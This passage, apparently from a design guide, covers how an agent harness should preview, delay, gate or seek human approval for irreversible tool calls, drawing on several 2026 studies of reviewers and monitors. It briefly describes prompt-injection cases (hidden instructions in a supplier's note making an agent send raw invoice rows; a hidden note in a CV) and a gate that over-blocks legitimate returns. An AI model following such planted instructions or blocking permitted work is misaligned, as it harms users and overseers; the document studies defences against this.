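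If the harness can't determine the answer to a question, it should assume the worse one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies this rule in its five-level scale of reversibility for agent actions, treating any unrecognised call as irreversible. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, supports asking both questions, since it counts irreversible actions and access to external systems as risk factors. It also recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments.

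The bottom-right cell should apply to few calls. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls from its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly work on files. The share is probably higher for calls to outside services, which are also more likely to lack a preview.

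### What counts as undoing

An effect may be irreversible even when an undo command exists. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state, the account in use can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. If an agent publishes a confidential price list for an hour, anyone who read it will still know the prices after the old page is restored.

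An undo can also destroy work that someone did after the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent editing a file and a colleague then editing a different paragraph. When the harness restored the saved original, it erased the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. Merging the texts removed only the agent's edit, but if both edits were on the same line, the harness had to leave the file for a person to sort out. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. These few constructed cases don't show how often this happens, but the harness clearly needs to check for later changes before it runs an undo.

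The harness also has to prepare the undo before the call, because the call may destroy information the undo needs. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for several agents working at once, divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, such as a copy of a database the agent is about to drop. The second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. External emails and payments have no third part, so the system holds those calls until the agents ordered before the calling agent have committed their work.

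### The limits of compensation

When an action cannot be undone, a second action such as a refund or a retraction may partly make up for it. This is called *compensation*. It is weaker than a preview because other people may already have responded to the first action.

In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws. Suppose the supplier has turned down another customer to make room for the order. The withdrawal cancels the offer, but the other customer has gone elsewhere, and none of the agent's tools can bring them back. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the company can only control whether and when the supplier sees the offer. Any check therefore has to happen before the agent sends it.

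Compensation can also cause a loss itself. If a payment request gets no reply and the agent issues a refund to be safe, the company loses money if the original payment never went through. A refund tool can avoid this by checking that the payment exists before refunding it.

Waghmare and Sufi separately classify actions as compensable when a known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost. By default, the agent must ask before taking such an action or stay within a pre-approved budget. A hotel booking with a €20 cancellation fee could qualify, but the offer to the supplier couldn't, because nobody can predict what the supplier will do with it.

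### Seven options, in order

The harness should try the options that disturb the work least before it asks anyone or refuses:

| Option | Main cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the affected objects and build a partial preview | Extra requests, and code for each tool |
| 2. Use a narrower or reversible tool | Someone has to build it, and saved copies take up space |
| 3. Act on one item first | One real effect, and a slower job |
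| 4. Get a quote or place a hold that expires | Stock or seats that nobody else can buy in the meantime |
| 5. Delay the effect so that someone can cancel it | A later result, and someone's attention during the delay |
| 6. Ask for approval with the gap stated | The reviewer's time |
| 7. Refuse | The work doesn't get done |

The harness should re-evaluate the two questions after each step, since the answers may have changed. Moving a file to the trash, for example, needs less scrutiny than deleting it permanently.

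Suppose an agent is about to close 60 dormant accounts through a billing service that has no dry run. The harness can read the accounts first and might find that two customers logged in last week. It can't check whether closing an account also cancels subscriptions with partner companies, so the partial preview has to list that as unchecked.

The harness could then replace `close_accounts` with `suspend_accounts`, if the service offers it and staff can lift a suspension. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends another narrower tool for critical tasks such as deleting dormant accounts. A fixed script does the work instead of the agent and writes an "undo file" that describes the original state.

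Next, the harness can suspend a single account, ideally a test account belonging to the company, and read everything again. If a partner subscription has stopped too, the reviewer learns this before it happens to 60 customers. But one item can be unrepresentative. In the earlier laptop example, the employee lost clearance only because the laptop was their fourth asset, so a trial on someone with no other equipment would not have revealed the problem.

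### Quotes and holds

A quote or a hold could have prevented the loss on the 1,500-euro trip, but a hold is useful only if its terms are available to the harness. Trofimov and Novikov note that the service has to declare when a hold expires, who can see it and how to release it. Without those details, the harness can't determine whether the hold itself commits the user to anything.

Holds are harder to manage when a purchase involves two of them. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases by agents, places one hold on the buyer's payment and another on the seller's goods. The holds run on separate clocks, and no rule can make them expire at the same moment. When one expires, the system promptly cancels the other. The system also stops confirming purchases some time before the payment hold expires.

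The time limits also determine whether a person has time to approve the action. According to the same design, sellers typically hold an appointment slot for minutes, stock for hours, and travel bookings for hours or days. A reviewer who takes an hour to answer may be in time for a flight but will usually be too late for an appointment. The approval should expire no later than the hold or the quote.

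### Delaying an effect and waiting for facts

A delay is useful when an action can't be reversed but is easy to cancel before it happens. For example, the harness can schedule an email for 15 minutes later, which helps only if someone checks for mistakes in that time and can stop it. IT Brew interviewed a consultant who set up a temporary buffer for new records at a cleaning company, because its agent might overwrite good ones. The system notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake.

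Sometimes no preview can exist yet because the outcome hasn't happened. Sharma (2026), in *FinalityBench*, simulated an online shop that has to decide whether to send goods while a payment is pending. The payment will settle or fail some minutes later, and until then no query can reveal which. Sharma compared simple programs with a reference program that knew in advance how the payment would turn out:

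| Rule | Exactly right decisions | Average loss per order, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $163.61 |
| Wait for a final status before any irreversible step | 85.4% | $31.37 |

Waiting was much better on average, but when the answer came after the shipping deadline, the cautious program lost $245.16 per order because the customer had already cancelled. The amounts depend on the simulation's prices and mix of orders. Still, a harness that waits needs its own deadline and a decision, made in advance, about what to do when that deadline passes.

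### Asking and refusing

If the earlier options leave a serious risk, the harness should ask a person whether to proceed and state what it couldn't check. This prompt records what was unknown and gives the person a chance to step in. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that both are missing when an agent silently proceeds despite uncertainty.

A fixed rule is better than asking a person when the possible loss is smaller than the cost of asking. In Sharma's simulation, handing an order to an analyst costs $18, while the goods in the cheapest order cost the shop about $15.

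The harness should refuse the call if it breaks a rule, or if the risk is serious and nobody is available to approve it. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails or when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers.

Refusing every irreversible call would block too much. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tested a gate that blocks a call unless it can find an adequate way to undo it. The tests covered six models handling simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, although a return is often what the customer has asked for.

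The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented. Even the gains for the airline may have had little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested the gate without its information about how to undo the airline's actions, which made it block almost every change. One model's score still improved about as much as with the full gate.

### What happens when a gate blocks the unknown

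A harness could instead block a call only when it lacks the evidence to judge that call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this policy in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November. They built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen backed by a monitor that records an agent's tool calls and traces which data went into each file.

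In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then tries to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the monitor has traced the file's contents, much as Cordon does for messages, and can compare them with the user's restriction. It gives one of three verdicts:

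- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the action breaks none of the user's instructions.
- **Violation:** the action would break an instruction.
- **Unknown:** the record is missing something that the monitor needs in order to decide.

Hossain and colleagues ran two agents, built on small open-weight models, with and without a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Each figure is out of 120 runs:

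| Agent's model | Unsafe effects, gate off | Unsafe effects, gate on | Legitimate tasks completed, gate off | Legitimate tasks completed, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

Most of this improvement probably came from blocking violations that the monitor recognised, rather than from blocking unknowns. In a separate test with complete records, the monitor returned "unknown" for only 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. The drawback of blocking unknowns became clearer when the researchers removed part of the record. Completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent with the gate on and complete records.

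Half of the test runs were also malicious, a far higher share than in ordinary work. If only one task in 100 were malicious, the gate would prevent about 38 unsafe effects and stop about 330 legitimate tasks per 10,000 tasks, at the Llama agent's rates. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. The rates are rough because the 120 malicious runs repeat just 24 attack scenarios.

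Hossain and colleagues suggest a different approach, in which the gate still blocks recognised violations but sends unknowns to a person and names the missing evidence. In the auditor example, the prompt might read "No record of where the data in `report.csv` came from." The reviewer could then open the file and look for raw invoice rows.

Prompting a reviewer is a better default than blocking when one is available and can check the missing fact. However, the researchers haven't tested this, and their user study examined how to arrange evidence, not how to divide work between the gate and a person. If the same gap in the record keeps causing prompts, the designer should fix it.

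### An email to 4,000 customers

Suppose a shop's agent is about to email new prices to 4,000 customers, but the mailing tool reports that it can't preview the call. Nobody can recall the emails, and they go to people outside the company, so the call belongs in the bottom-right cell.

The harness first reads the mailing list and fills in the template for a few customers. This shows the number of recipients, their countries and the text they would see, but not whether the mailing service removes people who have unsubscribed. Next, it saves the message as a draft and sends one copy to an employee. That test might reveal a greeting that reads "Dear {first_name}", but it can't show whether the list contains the wrong people.

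A quote or a hold doesn't help here, because customers can't receive an email provisionally. The harness can schedule the message for 30 minutes after approval, which leaves time to cancel it. Then it asks:

> This will send "New prices from 1 January" to 4,000 customers, and nobody can recall it after 15:30. The checks covered the number of recipients, their countries, and one test message, but **not whether the mailing service leaves out people who have unsubscribed**.

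The reviewer can look up the unsubscribe setting before deciding. If nobody answers, the harness leaves the draft unsent. A correction afterwards would be a poor substitute, because if the date is wrong, some customers will already have ordered early to avoid the increase, and a second email won't undo their purchases.

### A label on an internal ticket

Suppose the agent wants to change the label on an internal support ticket from `general` to `billing`, again without a preview. The harness can read the old label and restore it later. Labels can trigger other programs, so the harness also reads the ticket system's automation rules to check whether the change would affect anything outside the company's own records.

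If the new label triggers no rules, the harness saves the old label, makes the change and logs it. It doesn't ask anyone first, because a mistake here would do too little harm to justify the interruption. Before undoing the change later, the harness should check that the label is still `billing`, in case a colleague has changed it since.

Dayos, a case study in IMDA's framework, applies similar reasoning to its internal IT tickets. Its agent handles about 60% of them without an engineer, because the company considers them low in severity and fully reversible. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But the tickets the agent handles include password resets and access requests, which Waghmare and Sufi would put in a class that needs approval every time. Their caution is justified for sensitive data, since revoking access doesn't erase what someone has already read.

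The label change also needs more care if the harness finds a rule that reacts to it. If applying the `billing` label automatically sends the customer a payment reminder, the answers to the two questions are the same as for the price announcement. The harness should then hold the call for approval, even though the label itself is easy to change back.

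## Showing the preview to a reviewer

Once the harness holds a call for approval, the outcome depends on what the reviewer sees and how carefully they read it. Several 2026 studies tested this on people. Better information helped reviewers refuse more harmful actions, but some displays mainly made them more confident in wrong decisions.

### How commercial agents ask now

A preview on an approval prompt is useless if the product skips the prompt, and Michael and Roesner found Claude's chatbot doing this. The chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the logged tool call was marked as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

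The other products tested had different problems. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. In Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent delete files in a folder couldn't withdraw that permission during the session or by starting a new one. Codex users could turn its automated reviewer on or off only for all tools at once.

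These products change often, so some of this may be out of date. A designer who adds previews to an existing product should first test whether each setting produces a prompt.

### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts cancel out the time an agent saves, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

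Many of these reviewers look at only part of a request. About 32% check which file it names, and 25% focus on the command or the title. But 77% look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A preview can take advantage of this by making unexpected deletions obvious.

Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing about the dangers seems to ensure that developers look closely at the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) covers 203 developers who described how they supervise coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with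 agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to give unchecked approval to four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would favour previews, although cautious people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to approve carefully. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

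### The same requests on four screens

The best direct evidence on what to show comes from the user study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, the approval screen whose monitor and gate appeared in the previous section. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions, 240 per screen.

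The simplest screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them to each other.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
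|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the full log.

The ledger's further gain is much less certain. After the researchers adjusted for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, people using the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, which includes zero. The analysis was also exploratory, with no plan registered in advance. The ledger did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, and the interval for that saving just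 excludes zero.

Volunteers took at least twice as long to decide with either detailed screen as with the conventional prompt, and they rated the workload at 43 to 44 out of 100, compared with 27. Showing this much detail for every call would soon tire reviewers, which is another reason to reserve full previews for calls with serious effects.

### The ledger's four principles

In the invoice case from the previous section, the agent asks to send an auditor `report.csv`, which holds raw rows instead of the totals the user allowed. The ledger's screen for this request follows four principles:

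1. **Restate what the user asked for.** It quotes "summary totals only" word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember the restriction.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient come from the monitor's record, not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the review, the system checks the action again.
3. **State the combined consequence.** One statement connects the earlier steps to the pending one. It begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending it would give it to the auditor.
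4. **Make every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the two recorded events behind the statement, and any missing evidence appears as missing.

The statement describes the effect but not whether it violates the instruction, so the reviewer still has to compare the two. They may also need to open the file. The monitor treats a file as having the history of everything the agent read to make it, so a harmless file of totals calculated from the raw rows could have the same history as a file that contains the rows themselves.

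The ledger also didn't help with unsafe requests where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short for such cases. They suggest a small diagram of the files involved or a step-by-step explanation.

### When unsafe requests are rare

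Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, as in the test of the ledger's gate. Suppose instead that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people decide at the same rates as the volunteers did:

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved, out of 10 | Harmless actions refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | About 83 |
| With exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| With instructions and full log | 3.3 | About 124 |
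| Ledger | 2.4 | About 140 |

Reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions than those using the conventional prompt, but would also refuse nearly 60 more harmless ones. With either screen, about 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes. Because the ledger takes longer to read, 1,000 decisions at the median times would take more than nine hours, compared with four and a half with the conventional prompt.

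The real figures would probably differ. The volunteers had nothing of their own at stake, and they saw a violation in half the requests, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious. When nearly every request is harmless, people get used to approving. At the rates for the conventional prompt, reviewers would approve about 91% of the 1,000 requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's users, and the Anthropic report mentioned earlier gives 97%. Those are different people answering different requests, but if real reviewers do approve more readily, they will refuse fewer harmless actions than the table implies and miss more unsafe ones.

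A designer can measure this by planting unsafe requests among the real ones, with the harness set to block them whatever the reviewer decides. These requests have to be rare, or reviewers will become unusually alert, as they were in the experiment.

### Standing rules and the "ask" setting

Another way to reduce fatigue is to let users decide in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions. The other 7 were *overreach*, actions that went beyond those requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

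One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. Members of the third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
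| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts, but people who used them blocked less overreach than people who approved every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with model review was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent writing them.

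Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

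It is unclear why this group approved so much. They may have assumed their rules had already filtered out anything unwanted, but the experiment didn't test that. Some approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and few users would object to such a call. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

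The prompts described each action accurately and in plain language, including any amount or recipient. But an accurate preview of a lounge pass doesn't show that nobody asked for one, so the screen needs to compare the action with the request. The screen shouldn't rely on users to notice that they are losing control, since people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Yan recommends showing users examples of the resulting prompts before they choose "ask". The system could also learn from repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as a preference, because users may only be tired of being asked. A suggested rule should therefore take effect only after the user confirms it, and the system shouldn't suggest one for actions that can't be undone.

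### Whether previews create false assurance

Some people will object that previews could make review worse. A reviewer who sees only `cargo build` may realise that they don't know what it will do. If the screen shows a tidy list of effects instead, they may not wonder whether anything is missing.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced, half of them wrong. Participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots for every answer. For some answers, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting steps. A green check mark meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant something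 contradicted it.

With the list, people took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject an answer, instead of 271. But accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%, a difference of two answers out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. All of these results are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in false confidence only just excludes it.

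The check marks may have been part of the problem. They were based on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green check. In an earlier comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's process than with two other designs. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

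Partial checking can also make people overconfident. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing an agent's work who ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, but their success at finding defects varied widely. Automated reviewers can make this mistake too. GLM-5.3 did when it took a quick test on a small table as proof that a database change was safe.

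Warnings don't solve the problem. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. With a warning at the start, people noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact.

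People who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often ended up trusting the agent more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The alerts worked best where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

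These results are a reason to design previews carefully, but they don't show that people would do better without them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers made unsafe approvals about 40% less often with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and less than half as often with the ledger. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better with both. The ledger's statements came from recorded events, not from the agent's opinion of its own work, and the screen left the verdict to the reviewer.

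However, every statement the volunteers saw was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overreliance they want to prevent, and they call for a study of whether reviewers would catch one. Until then, the objection still applies to previews that are wrong or incomplete. A designer can test it by giving reviewers some previews with a known omission and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who see only the command. If the preview group approves harmful calls more often, the designer shouldn't show the preview in that form.

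### Laying out the screen

Nobody has tested a complete layout against the alternatives, so any advice must combine results from different experiments. For the invoice case, the approval screen might look like the example below. The wording is invented, and the right-hand column shows the source that the reviewer would see beside each line.

| What the reviewer reads | Source |
|---|---|
| **Sends the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. Nobody can recall the email.** | Event record; mail tool's declaration |
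| You asked for: "summary totals only" | Your original request |
| Attachment: `report.csv` (open) | The exact call |
| The agent copied the raw rows into this file (open steps 3 and 4) | Event record |
| The file may contain suppliers' bank details | **Predicted by a model; not checked** |
| Not checked: whether other people can read the auditor's inbox | No access to the auditor's mail system |

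The consequence comes first because so many people skim. In the ledger, the statement was directly above the approval buttons instead, but the study didn't compare positions. A short screen allows both positions because the whole preview fits between the heading and the buttons. On a long screen, the harness could keep the consequence visible while the reviewer scrolls.

The preview should include a line quoting the user's own words next to the consequence, so that the reviewer can notice a mismatch between the two. If the user never asked for anything like the proposed action, the line should read "Not part of your request". In Yan's experiment, such a line would have distinguished the lounge pass from the bookings the user wanted. The harness should take this line from the original request where it can, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also misjudge what belongs to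 it.

Links to evidence are useful only if reviewers can follow them quickly. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer who has to search through a long email thread may give up and guess. The link should open `report.csv` at the raw rows rather than open a long log at the top. For a deletion, it could open the one file that has no other copy.

The preview should show each piece of missing information on its own line and distinguish "not found" from "not checked". "No backup found" means the harness looked for one, while "backups not checked" means it didn't look, so one may well exist. The screen shouldn't have a green check mark for the call as a whole, because no preview can establish that an action is safe. A check mark beside a single fact, such as the recipient's address, does less harm if the reviewer can see what the harness compared it with.

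Actions that depend on each other should appear together. For changes to files, Zhong and colleagues argue for one review of the net result at the end of the session, which replaces many small decisions with a few better-informed ones. A flight and a hotel that share a budget should also appear on one screen before the agent pays for either. But a single review at the end doesn't suit every task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points.

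Large groups are also hard to review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over several files. A group should therefore contain only actions that share a limit or a consequence, with the most serious action at the top. The reviewer should be able to refuse one action without refusing the rest.

The reviewer also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. In the invoice case, "Don't send this file" leaves the agent free to make a file of totals and ask again, while "Don't send the auditor anything" ends that part of the task. With only a single "Deny" button, the agent has to guess which the reviewer meant, and it may try to send the same rows under another file name.
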